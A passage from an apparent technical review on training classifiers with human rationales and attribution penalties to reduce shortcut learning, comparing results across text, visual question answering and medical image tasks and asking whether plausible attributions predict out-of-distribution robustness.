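Pieke points out that the reversed version marks about nine times as many words, so the two conditions differ in how many words they mark as well as which ones. The reversed target is close to even attention because it divides the weight equally among roughly 90% of the text. Its good result on film reviews is therefore hard to reconcile with the failure of the even-attention baseline.

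On emotion detection with 300 training texts, reversed rationales lowered macro F1 on Reddit comments from 0.40 (no rationales) to 0.36, while human rationales gave 0.41. Human rationales did not help with small training sets on this task, so the benefit seen in sentiment analysis may not extend to other tasks.

### The same result with images

Research on visual question answering, where a network answers questions about a picture, had produced a similar result years earlier. These networks often ignore the picture and give whatever answer is most common for that type of question. Two methods, HINT and SCR, add a loss that makes the answer more sensitive to image regions that people consider relevant. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, retrained both with the wrong regions. They used a test set in which the common answers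 differ from those in training. Accuracy was 40.1% without either method, and otherwise as follows, averaged over five runs:

| Regions | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant according to people | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn on every pass through the data | 48.1 | 49.2 |

Accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra loss made the networks lose what they had learned about which answers were common in training. They then tried a loss that uses no image regions and penalises high scores for any answer. Applying it to 1% of the training data raised test accuracy to 48.9%.

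This is stronger evidence than the text results, because the random and human versions are almost equal and the baseline is sound. But the test reverses the usual answers, so a model can score higher by forgetting the common answers it learned in training. On a dataset where common answers stay the same, the human, irrelevant and random versions all lowered accuracy, from 64.4% to between 59.1% and 61.5%. Moving from film reviews to restaurant reviews does not reverse the usual answers, so the same mechanism need not explain gains in text classification.

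Later work disputes how far the finding extends. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that many training and test questions lack the visual information needed to answer them, which hides the benefit of correct regions. In one dataset, a common way of matching regions to questions marked 5.4 objects per question as relevant, when only about 2.6 were. *VisFIS* (2022) used different training objectives and found that human annotations worked better than random ones.

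### Where the choice of words mattered

Random tokens do not always match human rationales in text classification. When Stacey and colleagues shuffled the rationales in their language inference experiments, accuracy fell below that of ordinary training. Their training set was very large, so memorisation was probably a minor problem and a misleading target had little benefit to offset its harm. In the full-data results for BERT on SST and HateXplain, human rationales also did better than random tokens on OOD data, but only by about 0.01, which could easily be chance.

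The difference was larger when DeBERTa was trained on 500 HateXplain posts. Its F1 on other HateXplain posts was 0.39 with ordinary training, 0.51 with random tokens and 0.65 with human rationales. On the OOD sets, however, its average F1 was 0.35 with either random tokens or human rationales, below the 0.45 with ordinary training.

Random tokens can also be informative, which makes the control harder to beat. Annotators leave some good evidence unmarked, and in a short excerpt the control may well select it, as with "thin" in the example. The contrast would be clearer in long texts with few marked words, provided that the target gave those words most of the attention. Researchers can test human rationales more directly with a known shortcut. Herrewijnen and colleagues planted one in the training data and did find an advantage for human rationales.

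## When does a human rationale protect against a shortcut?

Whether a rationale helps against a shortcut depends on how well the shortcut and the marked words each predict the label in the training data and in new data. An invented example with two cues makes this precise.

### Two competing cues

Suppose every review contains one sentiment word, which agrees with the label 90% of the time in any dataset. In the training data, the punctuation agrees with the label 95% of the time, because positive reviews tend to have exclamation marks and negative ones question marks. Both labels are equally common, and the two cues are independent given the label.

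The best classifier adds up the evidence from both cues, weighting each by its log-odds:

$$w_{\text{word}} = \ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} = 2.20 \qquad\qquad w_{\text{punctuation}} = \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} = 2.94$$

The punctuation has a larger weight than the sentiment word, so the classifier always predicts the label that the punctuation indicates, even when the two cues conflict. It is right 95% of the time on data like its training set, but only 5% of the time if the link between punctuation and label reverses. A classifier that relies only on the sentiment word is right 90% of the time in both cases.

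Relying on the word gains 85 percentage points of accuracy if the pattern reverses and loses 5 if it holds. If the punctuation agrees with the label in a share $q$ of new reviews, the classifier that relies on punctuation has accuracy $q$ and the one that relies on the word has accuracy 90%, so the rationale improves accuracy only when $q$ is below 90%. The rationale can lower accuracy even on data that differ greatly from the training set, such as reviews of restaurants instead of films, if the punctuation pattern still holds.

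The rationale also makes no difference if the marked evidence already outweighs the shortcut. If the word agreed with the label 97% of the time, its weight would be 3.48, and ordinary training would produce a classifier that follows the word whenever it conflicts with the punctuation. Longer texts have a similar effect. Suppose a review has two independent sentiment words, each 90% reliable. When the words agree, their combined weight of 4.39 exceeds that of the punctuation, so the punctuation decides only the 18% of reviews where the words disagree. With the punctuation reversed, this classifier still scores 82%, compared with 90% for one that uses the words alone.

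A partial shift towards the rationale may have no effect on predictions. If ER raises the word's weight from 2.20 to 2.90, the word's share of the total weight grows from 43% to almost 50%, but the punctuation still outweighs the word whenever the two conflict, so no prediction changes.

### Planted punctuation

Herrewijnen and colleagues created a similar conflict in real reviews. They sampled 500 IMDb reviews and altered 25%, 50% or 75% of them. In the altered positive reviews, they replaced all full stops and question marks with exclamation marks. In the altered negative ones, they replaced all full stops and exclamation marks with question marks. This cue always matches the label in the altered reviews and is absent from the others.

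They guided last-layer attention as before and tested on reviews with the planted pattern, reviews with it reversed, and unaltered reviews. The random-token control never selected exclamation or question marks, so it also directed attention away from the cue, but only the human rationales directed it towards the words that justify the label.

The table gives BERT's F1 scores with the squared error loss, averaged over three seeds. On reviews with the planted pattern, all three versions scored 1.00.

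| Reviews altered | Test reviews | No rationales | Random tokens | Human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Unaltered | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 25% | Reversed | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 50% | Unaltered | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 50% | Reversed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 75% | Unaltered | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| 75% | Reversed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Human rationales help most clearly on unaltered reviews when 75% of the training reviews contain the cue. Squared error was the best loss here, but the average over all five losses is also higher with human rationales (0.77) than with random tokens (0.60). On the ordinary datasets, human rationales and random tokens performed about equally well.

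Much less changed when the punctuation contradicted the text. Even the best score on reversed reviews, 0.27, is far below the roughly 0.5 expected from guessing, so the classifier still followed the punctuation most of the time. A classifier that ignored the punctuation should score about 0.90, as on unaltered reviews.

Human rationales probably improved BERT's use of sentiment words without ending its reliance on punctuation. The punctuation cue appears in 375 of the 500 reviews, and BERT can classify those from the cue alone. Their classification loss soon falls close to zero, so that loss forces BERT to learn about words only from the other 125. The explanation loss, however, directs attention to the marked words in all 500. After training, BERT can use those words when the cue is absent, but the cue still outweighs them when it is present.

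DeBERTa relied less on the planted cue to begin with. On unaltered reviews it scored at least 0.88 without rationales, whatever the share of altered reviews. These are its F1 scores on reversed reviews with absolute error, the loss that showed the largest advantage for human rationales at 25%:

| Reviews altered | No rationales | Random tokens | Human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
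| 50% | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 75% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.37 |

With 25% of the reviews altered, switching from BERT to DeBERTa raised the score on reversed reviews from 0.07 to 0.51, a larger gain than human rationales gave BERT. It is uncertain whether rationales help DeBERTa further, because the standard deviations in these settings reach 0.34 with only three seeds. With order loss, random tokens did as well as human rationales when 25% or 50% of the reviews were altered.

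Some of the published figures also look like copying errors. With squared error, DeBERTa's averages are all the same for human rationales and random tokens, even though the measure of how well attention matches the human rationales should differ. For both models, the standard deviations on unaltered reviews are identical to those on reviews with the planted pattern in every setting, so they don't reliably show how much BERT's 0.83 and 0.57 vary between runs.

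With half the reviews altered, scores on reversed reviews rose with the weight of the explanation loss, $\lambda$, for both models when the loss used human rationales. However, researchers usually choose $\lambda$ by performance on held-out data from the same source. In the two-cue example, the classifier that follows the punctuation would score higher on such data, by 95% to 90%, so researchers would choose a $\lambda$ that is too small to help. Choosing a better value requires some texts in which the shortcut fails.

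The change in BERT barely showed in its SHAP attributions. With 75% of the reviews altered, the attributions' AUC was 0.54 without rationales and 0.55 with human rationales, although F1 on unaltered reviews rose by 0.28. AUC may be too coarse to show the change. If an average review has about 25 sentence endings among its 456 unmarked tokens, moving all 25 from the top of the ranking to the bottom raises the AUC by only about 0.05.

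### Naming what to ignore

Researchers who know the shortcut can penalise the model for relying on it instead of marking good evidence. Several early methods did this for words that name social groups.

Liu and Avci trained their toxicity classifier on 95,692 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. For each identity word on a list, they added $\lambda a_t^2$ to the loss, where $a_t$ is the word's integrated-gradients attribution. The toxicity probability of "I am gay" fell from 0.915 to 0.141, almost the same as the 0.144 for "I am straight".

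They compared this penalty with replacing all identity words by a single placeholder token. They tested both methods on real comments and on artificial sentences made by putting different identity words into templates such as "I am…" and "I hate…". All figures are averages over five runs.

| Training | F1, all comments | F1, comments with identity words | AUC, artificial sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
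| Ordinary | 0.728 | 0.692 | 0.885 |
| Placeholder | 0.607 | 0.528 | 0.930 |
| Attribution penalty | 0.752 | 0.697 | 0.952 |

Both methods reduced the bias, but the placeholder also discarded useful information, so classification of real comments got worse. The penalty avoided that loss but raised training time from 1 minute to 30.

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, extended the idea to BERT. They trained a simple classifier on Gab posts and picked 25 group names, such as "muslim" and "black", from the words with the largest weights. Their penalty uses an attribution that masks a word $w$ in a text $x$ and measures the change in the classifier's score $s$ for "hate":

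$$\phi(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[s(x) - s(x \setminus w)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \alpha\sum_{w}\phi(w)^2$$

The average is over alternative neighbouring words supplied by a language model. Averaging separates a group name's own effect from its effect in combination with its neighbours, so the classifier can still treat a group name as hateful in a hateful context. A simpler version, called occlusion, masks the word only in its original context.

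They counted false alarms on 12,500 New York Times articles that mention these groups, assuming that none contained hate speech. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, later repeated most of the experiment with the original code. The table gives F1 on Gab posts and accuracy on the news articles, as percentages.

| Training | Gab, original | News, original | Gab, repeat | News, repeat |
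|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 77.8 | 60.1 | 70.5 |
| Group names removed | 63.4 | 89.8 | 57.8 | 84.4 |
| Occlusion, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 89.4 | 56.5 | 90.2 |
| Sampled contexts, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2 | 64.2 | 74.6 |
| Sampled contexts, α = 1 | 66.7 | 90.1 | – | – |

In the original results, the stronger penalty with sampled contexts prevented as many false alarms as removing the names, and its F1 on Gab was about three points higher. Scores for hate speech were lower throughout the replication. With the weaker penalty, it showed gains of about four points on both tests, but the ten runs varied so much that neither gain is statistically significant. The replication did reproduce the large reduction in false alarms with occlusion.

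Results for classifiers trained on the white supremacist forum Stormfront were less consistent. Kennedy and colleagues reported that the stronger penalty raised accuracy on news articles from 92.3% to 95.4%, whereas Purohit and colleagues measured a drop from 91.9% to 90.9%.

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, used a different attribution method, contextual decomposition. It splits the signal in every layer into one part from chosen input features and another from everything else. At the output, the first part is the attribution, and the loss penalises its distance from a target, such as zero for an irrelevant feature. The calculation runs forwards through the network together with the prediction, so training doesn't need the second derivatives that gradient attributions require. The method can also penalise interactions between features.

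Their main test used photographs of skin lesions. About half of the photographs of benign lesions included a coloured patch, and none of the malignant ones did. On test images without patches, F1 was 0.56 with ordinary training and 0.61 with the penalty. Removing the images with patches from the training set gave 0.59, which achieved most of the gain without using attributions. Penalising gradients, as Ross and colleagues had proposed, lowered F1 to 0.46, but memory limits had forced the researchers to use a small batch size and a low learning rate for that method.

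### Penalising the cue or rewarding the evidence

In the two-cue example, a penalty that removes the punctuation's weight solves the problem immediately, because the sentiment word then decides every case. Rewarding the word is less direct, since no prediction changes until its weight exceeds the punctuation's. Penalising the shortcut also lets the classifier use the rest of the text. By contrast, forcing the classifier to rely on the marked words reduced accuracy even on new data, probably because it excluded useful context such as "but".

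Kennedy and colleagues penalise an attribution that, like Resck and colleagues' loss, depends on the classifier's output for altered texts, so rearranging attention in the last layer isn't enough to reduce either.

Rewarding the evidence doesn't require knowing the shortcut in advance, whereas a list of words to ignore protects only against the words on it. Herrewijnen and colleagues did not try penalising attention to the planted punctuation alone, so their results don't show how much better a known list would have done. One of their losses, attention mass, penalises attention to every unmarked token, including the punctuation. With human rationales, it reached an F1 of 0.23 on reversed reviews when 25% of the training reviews were altered, and zero when larger shares were altered.

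Liu and Avci both rewarded and penalised attributions, for different purposes. Rewarding attributions on known toxic words improved accuracy greatly when they used 1% or 5% of the training data, but little when they used more. At the smallest sizes, a rule that flagged any comment containing a listed word did better than both the classifier trained with this reward and the one trained without it. If a word list captures most of the useful evidence, applying it directly may work better than training a network to match it.

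Training a classifier to ignore a cue can also go too far. Liu and Avci acknowledge that their classifier overlooks identity words even when someone uses them as insults. Kennedy and colleagues found that removing more group names from a simple classifier reduced false alarms but made it worse at detecting hate speech. The best weight for a group name isn't always zero, because a word that is misleading by itself can be necessary evidence in context.

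### Rationales that contain the shortcut

A rationale can't protect against a shortcut that it includes. In Zaidan and colleagues' example, "The romance was enchanting", the word of praise is "enchanting", but the highlighted phrase also includes the genre word "romance", a possible shortcut. An explanation loss that divides the target equally among the marked words rewards attention to "romance" as much as to "enchanting".

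*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example. If "performances" mostly appears in phrases such as "strong and exquisite performances", a classifier may treat it as praise and misclassify "lackluster performances" as positive. An annotator who highlights whole phrases would mark "performances" every time.

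Chew and colleagues also studied how such a word comes to influence a classifier. From a sample of 50,000 Amazon reviews, they built a biased training set in which every review containing "movie" was negative. Before fine-tuning, the words that RoBERTa represented most similarly to "movie" included "film" and "picture". Afterwards, they included "flawed" and "disappointing". ER that directs attention to "movie" would not undo this change. Chew and colleagues instead penalise changes in the network's parameters or in its representations of words, so that "movie" keeps its original meaning. Their method requires neither rationales nor a list of shortcuts.

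Annotators of hate speech may well mark the name of the group under attack, since the post would not be hateful in the same way without it. Rewarding a classifier for attending to such rationales could strengthen the reaction to group names that Kennedy and colleagues wanted to weaken. Marking only the hostile words would reduce this risk, but the classifier may need both the name and the hostile words to recognise an attack.

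Even a correct keyword can become a shortcut if the classifier reads nothing else. *MASKER* (Moon, Mo and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that must recognise texts about the company Apple. The word "apple" is good evidence in the training data, but it also appears in "I ate an apple this morning", and texts about the company may not contain it. The method selects keywords automatically from a trained model's attention. It then trains the network to reconstruct hidden keywords from the context, and to be uncertain about the label when much of the context is hidden. This second objective is almost the opposite of *UNIREX*'s sufficiency loss, which rewards a confident prediction from the most important words alone.

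Moon and colleagues report that the generalisation gap fell from 19.2 to 10.9 points for classifiers trained on food reviews and tested on film reviews. They also ran a random-word control on a different task, recognising reviews of product types absent from training. The AUC was 80.6 for ordinary BERT, 80.5 for BERT trained to reconstruct random words and 83.3 for BERT trained to reconstruct the keywords. The choice of words mattered on this task, but the benefit came from making the classifier depend less on the keywords.

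### Finding unknown shortcuts first

*UNMASK*, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, searches for shortcuts without a human-written list of them. A language model reads batches of unlabelled training texts and proposes patterns as short pieces of code that return true or false for any text. Statistical tests keep only the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. The method then checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often on texts that contain the pattern but have a different label.

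The last step tests whether the classifier relies on the pattern. GPT-4o edits the pattern out of a text, and another language model checks that the meaning relevant to the label is unchanged. If the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern falls significantly, the classifier was using the pattern. In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had preserved the correct label.

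On the language inference dataset MNLI, this process reduced 625 candidates to ten patterns. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. In the strongest pattern, the two sentences shared more than two words, and removing this overlap lowered the probability of the associated label by 15 points.

Ravuru and Srivastava used methods other than ER to reduce BERT's reliance on these patterns. Their best method for this task reweights the training examples and trains the classifier alongside a simple model that uses only the shortcuts, so that the classifier learns mainly from what the shortcuts can't explain. The method raised accuracy on HANS, a test for shortcuts, by 12.6 points to 65.0%. Stacey and colleagues' rationales had raised it by 1.6 points, but with a model trained on a different dataset.

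A penalty on individual tokens would be hard to apply to word overlap, because overlap is a relation between two sentences and there is no particular word whose attribution should be zero. A penalty on interactions, such as the one Rieger and colleagues propose, might work in principle.

Without using demographic labels, *UNMASK* found patterns that covered six of eight identity groups in CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns to build balanced training data and retrained BERT's last layer on it. They measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments about each group. The lowest of these 16 accuracies rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

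The pattern with the largest effect on toxicity predictions was the presence of derogatory terms such as "idiot". *UNMASK* classes this pattern as a shortcut, but most annotators would mark such words as the reason for the label, and Liu and Avci rewarded attention to them. Intervention can prove that a classifier relies on a word, but people still have to judge whether it should. A rationale could inform that judgement, as long as the annotator has marked only what justifies the label.

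The method also can't find shortcuts that are hard to express as a simple test, such as topic and style. Invariant risk minimisation compares training data from several sources and favours cues whose relation to the label stays the same, so the shortcut doesn't have to be named. If the punctuation in the two-cue example agreed with the label 95% of the time in one source and 80% in another, while the sentiment word stayed at 90%, the difference would identify the punctuation as the shortcut. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, November 2026) found that this approach rejected several types of shortcut in text, even when the sources differed only a little. Shortcuts that carry meaning, such as group names, required careful tuning of the penalty.

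## Can plausibility scores identify the more robust model?

A developer who can't name the shortcuts in advance may still train several classifiers and try to pick the most robust one. Accuracy on held-out data from the training source helps little when the candidates are nearly tied. Ferreira and colleagues trained 15 ordinary classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. The standard deviation of their F1 scores was 0.57 points on held-out SST excerpts and 4.38 points on Movies. A run one standard deviation above the average therefore classifies about 10 more of the 872 SST excerpts correctly than a run one standard deviation below it, and about 35 more of the 399 long Movies reviews.

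Guiding attention reduces the variation between random seeds on Movies but doesn't eliminate it. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, guiding attention made BERT runs with different seeds agree more often on 10 of 14 tasks.

Plausibility seems a natural way to choose between training runs. If more plausible attributions do lead to greater robustness, as assumed, the run with the most plausible attributions should do best on out-of-distribution data.

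### Predicting OOD accuracy

Ferreira and colleagues tested this by plotting the OOD F1 of each run against its F1 on SST, the plausibility of its attributions on SST, and their plausibility on OOD data. They found no clear correlation with any of the three. For SST, they also tried other plausibility metrics and attribution techniques and got the same result.

They published scatter plots without correlation coefficients, so a weak relationship remains possible. With 15 runs, a correlation must exceed about 0.51 to be significant at the 5% level. Noise in the measurements also hides real relationships:

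$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y}$$

Here $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the shares of the variation in each score that reflect real differences between runs. If both are one half, a true correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.3, which would usually go undetected with 15 runs.

Results vary more between training methods than between seeds. The next table shows Ferreira and colleagues' results for each method, averaged over 15 runs. The plausibility column gives the AUC on SST of DecompX attributions with the classification layer, and the last column gives the mean F1 across Movies, Yelp, IMDb and Amazon.

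| Training | F1, held-out SST | Plausibility | Average OOD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 92.95 | 0.585 | 90.1 |
| Joint, attention | 93.56 | 0.584 | 91.0 |
| Joint, rollout | 93.19 | 0.586 | 90.9 |
| Joint, input times gradient | 92.91 | 0.580 | 90.4 |
| Constrained, attention | 93.41 | 0.576 | 89.8 |
| Constrained, rollout | 90.78 | 0.769 | 88.1 |
| Constrained, input times gradient | 90.64 | 0.613 | 82.0 |

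Constrained rollout has the highest plausibility but is two points worse than ordinary training on OOD data. Joint attention, which has the highest F1 on SST, also has the highest OOD average. Across the seven methods, the rank correlation with OOD F1 is 0.75 for F1 on SST and −0.43 for plausibility. Neither correlation is significant with so few methods, but F1 on SST does at least identify the two worst ones. It is much less useful for choosing between seeds.

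### Sufficiency and useful rationales

A developer might also want to know whether a set of rationales is worth training on. Kamp and colleagues expected rationales to help most when sufficiency is low, meaning that the marked words alone give the classifier about as much confidence as the full text. For each dataset, they compared average sufficiency with the gain from guided attention, expressed as a share of the largest possible gain:

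$$\frac{F_{\text{guided}} - F_{\text{ordinary}}}{1 - F_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

For BERT, the rank correlation was −0.49, in the expected direction, but with only six datasets it was far from significant (p = 0.33). The other three models showed weak correlations or none.

The pattern was the opposite for individual texts. Kamp and colleagues compared the 10% of texts with the highest sufficiency scores to the 10% with the lowest. On the task where guidance helped BERT most, the guided classifier's accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the high-scoring texts. On the task where guidance helped least, the gap was 15 points. For ModernBERT, the gaps were 1 and −7 points.

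Part of this pattern follows from how sufficiency is defined. Kamp and colleagues compute it for the correct label. With two labels, a score above 0.5 is therefore possible only if the ordinary classifier gives that label a probability above 0.5 on the full text, which makes its prediction correct. A score below −0.5 means its prediction is wrong. High scores on correctly classified texts are therefore poor evidence about the rationales.

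With guidance, the classifier's sufficiency scores moved further from zero or became more variable. If guidance had made the marked words sufficient for the classifier, the scores should have moved towards zero.

### A fuller test with images

The most thorough earlier test comes from visual question answering. In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal trained networks that receive an image as a set of detected objects, together with human annotations of which objects matter. They added four losses to the ordinary one:

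$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} + \lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{unc}} + \lambda_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \lambda_5\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}$$

For the question "What colour is the cube?", the sufficiency loss is small if the network answers correctly when it receives only the cube. The uncertainty loss is small if the network gives every answer the same probability when the cube is missing. The other two losses act on the attribution instead of changing the input. The alignment loss is small if the gradient attributions resemble the human annotation, and the invariance loss pushes the attributions of irrelevant objects towards zero.

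To create OOD data, the researchers grouped questions by their first few words and split each group 80 to 20 between the ID and OOD sets, choosing at random which set got the larger share. Question types that are common in one set are therefore often rare in the other. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a network called UpDn. CLEVR-XAI contains computer-generated scenes with exact annotations, and the other two datasets contain photographs.

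| Training | CLEVR-XAI, ID | CLEVR-XAI, OOD | GQA, OOD | VQA-HAT, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.37 | 36.80 | 31.80 | 28.76 |
| Random objects hidden | 71.72 | 39.08 | 31.65 | 29.34 |
| All four losses | 72.82 | 43.78 | 34.88 | 31.21 |
| All four, random annotations | 69.70 | 33.28 | 29.93 | 27.51 |

On CLEVR-XAI, the full method beat the best version without human annotations by 4.7 points. Training with random annotations produced a worse network than ordinary training, unlike in Shrestha and colleagues' experiments with earlier methods. Randomising the annotations for the sufficiency loss alone reduced OOD accuracy from 43.78% to 36.70%, and doing so for the alignment loss alone reduced it to 39.58%. With random annotations for the invariance loss alone, accuracy was 44.20%, so correct annotations made no useful difference there.

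The best method, which used all four losses, had less plausible attributions than ordinary training. Plausibility here is the rank correlation between attributions and human annotations, multiplied by 100. It was 22.7 with all four losses, 28.8 for ordinary training and 37.2 with the alignment loss alone. A developer who chose by plausibility would have picked the alignment loss alone, which had 41.61% OOD accuracy, over the best method. Across all the UpDn models on this dataset, the correlation between plausibility and accuracy was only 0.14 ± 0.19.

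The pattern was clearer for individual predictions. Ying and colleagues grouped about four million of them by how faithful their attributions were, as measured by sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Among predictions with the most faithful attributions, the network was correct about 90% of the time when plausibility was highest and about 12.5% of the time when it was lowest. When attributions were unfaithful, plausibility was essentially unrelated to accuracy.

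The researchers note that these trends aren't necessarily causal. Their attributions explain the answer the network gave, even when it was wrong. If the network gives the colour of a sphere when asked about the cube, a faithful attribution will highlight the sphere and so won't match the annotation. Some of the correlation therefore arises because wrong answers tend to be based on the wrong objects. A mismatch may help identify doubtful predictions, but finding one requires a human annotation for each image, and it doesn't show which of two networks will be more robust.

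To study the same question, Ying and colleagues turned the sufficiency, uncertainty and invariance goals into "right for the right reasons" metrics, such as accuracy when the network receives only the relevant objects. They then built statistical models to predict OOD accuracy from measurements on ID data, fitting each model on 90 trained networks and testing it on 10 others.

| Predictors | Correlation with OOD accuracy |
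|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 0.863 |
| ID accuracy and right-reason metrics | 0.852 |
| ID accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness | 0.861 |
| ID accuracy and average confidence | 0.907 |

Adding the right-reason metrics did not consistently improve the correlation. They raised it from 0.859 to 0.875 on GQA but lowered it from 0.850 to 0.846 on VQA-HAT. Confidence did not help with a second network, LXMERT.

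In-distribution accuracy predicts out-of-distribution robustness well here because the networks differ in their training losses as well as their seeds. This is consistent with Ferreira and colleagues' comparison of methods.

### More plausible, but not more robust

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested the same four losses separately on images with planted shortcuts. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and trained networks to recognise the clothing. The shortcut was a coloured patch in the corner, the type of background or a colour tint over the whole image. It matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images and was random in the shifted test images.

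The sufficiency loss, which trains on the clothing alone, raised average accuracy on the shifted images by up to 4.8 points. The alignment and invariance losses raised it by at most 1.6 points, although they increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 points. That increase was clearest for gradient attributions, which training had guided, and weaker for LIME, SHAP and a method that covers parts of the image. None of the losses helped noticeably when the training data contained no shortcut.

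Dembinsky and colleagues also measured what each network relied on by showing it the clothing without the shortcut and the shortcut without the clothing. They subtracted the second accuracy from the first:

$$\Phi = A_{\text{clothing}} - A_{\text{shortcut}}$$

A network with accuracies of 70% and 40% has the same $\Phi$ as one with 40% and 10%, so the two accuracies matter as well as $\Phi$. The sufficiency loss most reliably made networks rely more on the clothing when the shortcut was a patch or a strongly correlated background. It worked less well for the tint, because isolating the clothing doesn't remove a tint that covers it.

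Faithfulness was no better as a guide to robustness. When backgrounds matched the label 95% of the time, the sufficiency loss raised accuracy on shifted images and made the network rely more on the clothing, but faithfulness fell for all six attribution techniques. An attribution that highlights a shortcut is faithful if the network relies on that shortcut, so a network can have highly faithful attributions and still be fragile.

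Dembinsky and colleagues see the plausibility results as a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise it directly. They chose the weight of each loss by accuracy on the shifted test images, so the reported gains are somewhat inflated. Choosing the weights by plausibility, faithfulness or reliance could change which loss looked best.

Medical images show a similar gap between attributions and accuracy. In *Learning from the Right Regions*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) trained four networks to detect 14 abnormalities in chest X-rays. They penalised attributions outside the boxes radiologists had drawn.

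| Network | Share of attribution inside boxes | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 → 0.625 | 0.690 → 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 → 0.551 | 0.617 → 0.654 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 → 0.403 | 0.632 → 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 → 0.570 | 0.683 → 0.699 |

The share inside the boxes rose greatly for every network, while F1 rose for three and fell for one. Faruqui and Dubey trained each version once, used the same attribution technique for training and scoring, and did not test on OOD data. Their results therefore show how easily guidance can shift attributions, but not whether it made the networks more robust.

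### From images to text

Ferreira and colleagues found that in text classifiers, too, attention guidance can change an attribution without changing the evidence behind the prediction. The size of the gains in image experiments is less likely to carry over to text. On OOD questions from CLEVR-XAI, UpDn, which was trained from scratch, gained 7.0 points over ordinary training, while LXMERT, which starts from a pretrained network as BERT does, gained only 1.1.

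Words also depend on their context more than a picture of a shirt depends on its background. Suppose only "wonderfully acted" is marked in "the plot is thin but wonderfully acted". An uncertainty loss would train the classifier to treat "the plot is thin but" as neutral, although it is evidence for a negative label. A sufficiency loss would be safer, because the marked words support the correct label. The closest test in text is Katakkar and colleagues' extraction method, which helped on reviews but not on tweets.

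The type of shortcut matters in text too. Deleting the unmarked words can remove a shortcut such as a director's name or an exclamation mark, much as cutting out the clothing removes a patch. Writing style, like the colour tint, can affect the marked words themselves, so deleting the unmarked words may not remove it.

### What a developer can test instead

Even a strong correlation across models would not prove that plausible attributions make a classifier robust, because a network that trained better might have both more plausible attributions and higher OOD accuracy. A lack of correlation would not prove that reliance on the marked words has no effect either, since this reliance might add two points of OOD accuracy by removing a shortcut and lose two by excluding useful context.

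Changing the input while keeping the classifier fixed gives more direct evidence. A developer can replace directors' names with unknown ones, or change the punctuation, and count how many predictions change. This needs no new labels if the edits preserve the meaning, because the prediction should stay the same. Dembinsky and colleagues' comparison also has a text version, in which the classifier sees the marked words alone and then the suspected shortcut alone, but edits that leave a normal sentence are better. All these tests need a suspected shortcut, which a method such as *UNMASK* can suggest.

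Contrast sets, which Joshi and colleagues used alongside ordinary OOD data, test whether the prediction changes when the meaning does. The best measure is the share of pairs in which the classifier gets both the original and the edited text right, which can't be worked out from the accuracy on each set. A classifier that is right on 90% of the originals and 85% of the edited texts could get both right in anywhere from 75% to 85% of the pairs.

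A developer can estimate OOD accuracy directly by labelling a small sample of texts from the new source. Suppose classifier A is right and B wrong on 7% of the new texts, and B is right and A wrong on 3%, so A is four percentage points more accurate. If the developer labels 100 random texts and picks whichever classifier does better, tossing a coin if they tie, they will pick A about 90% of the time. With 200 texts, this rises to about 96%. At the 141 seconds per label that Joshi and colleagues measured, labelling 100 texts takes about four hours.

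Smaller differences are harder to detect. If A were only one point better and the two models still disagreed on 10% of texts, a developer with 200 labels would pick A only about two times in three, though a wrong choice would lose just one point of accuracy. With 15 candidates, the winner's score will probably overstate its accuracy because luck helped it win, so the developer needs a second sample to estimate that accuracy. Both samples must come from the same source as the texts the classifier will be used on.
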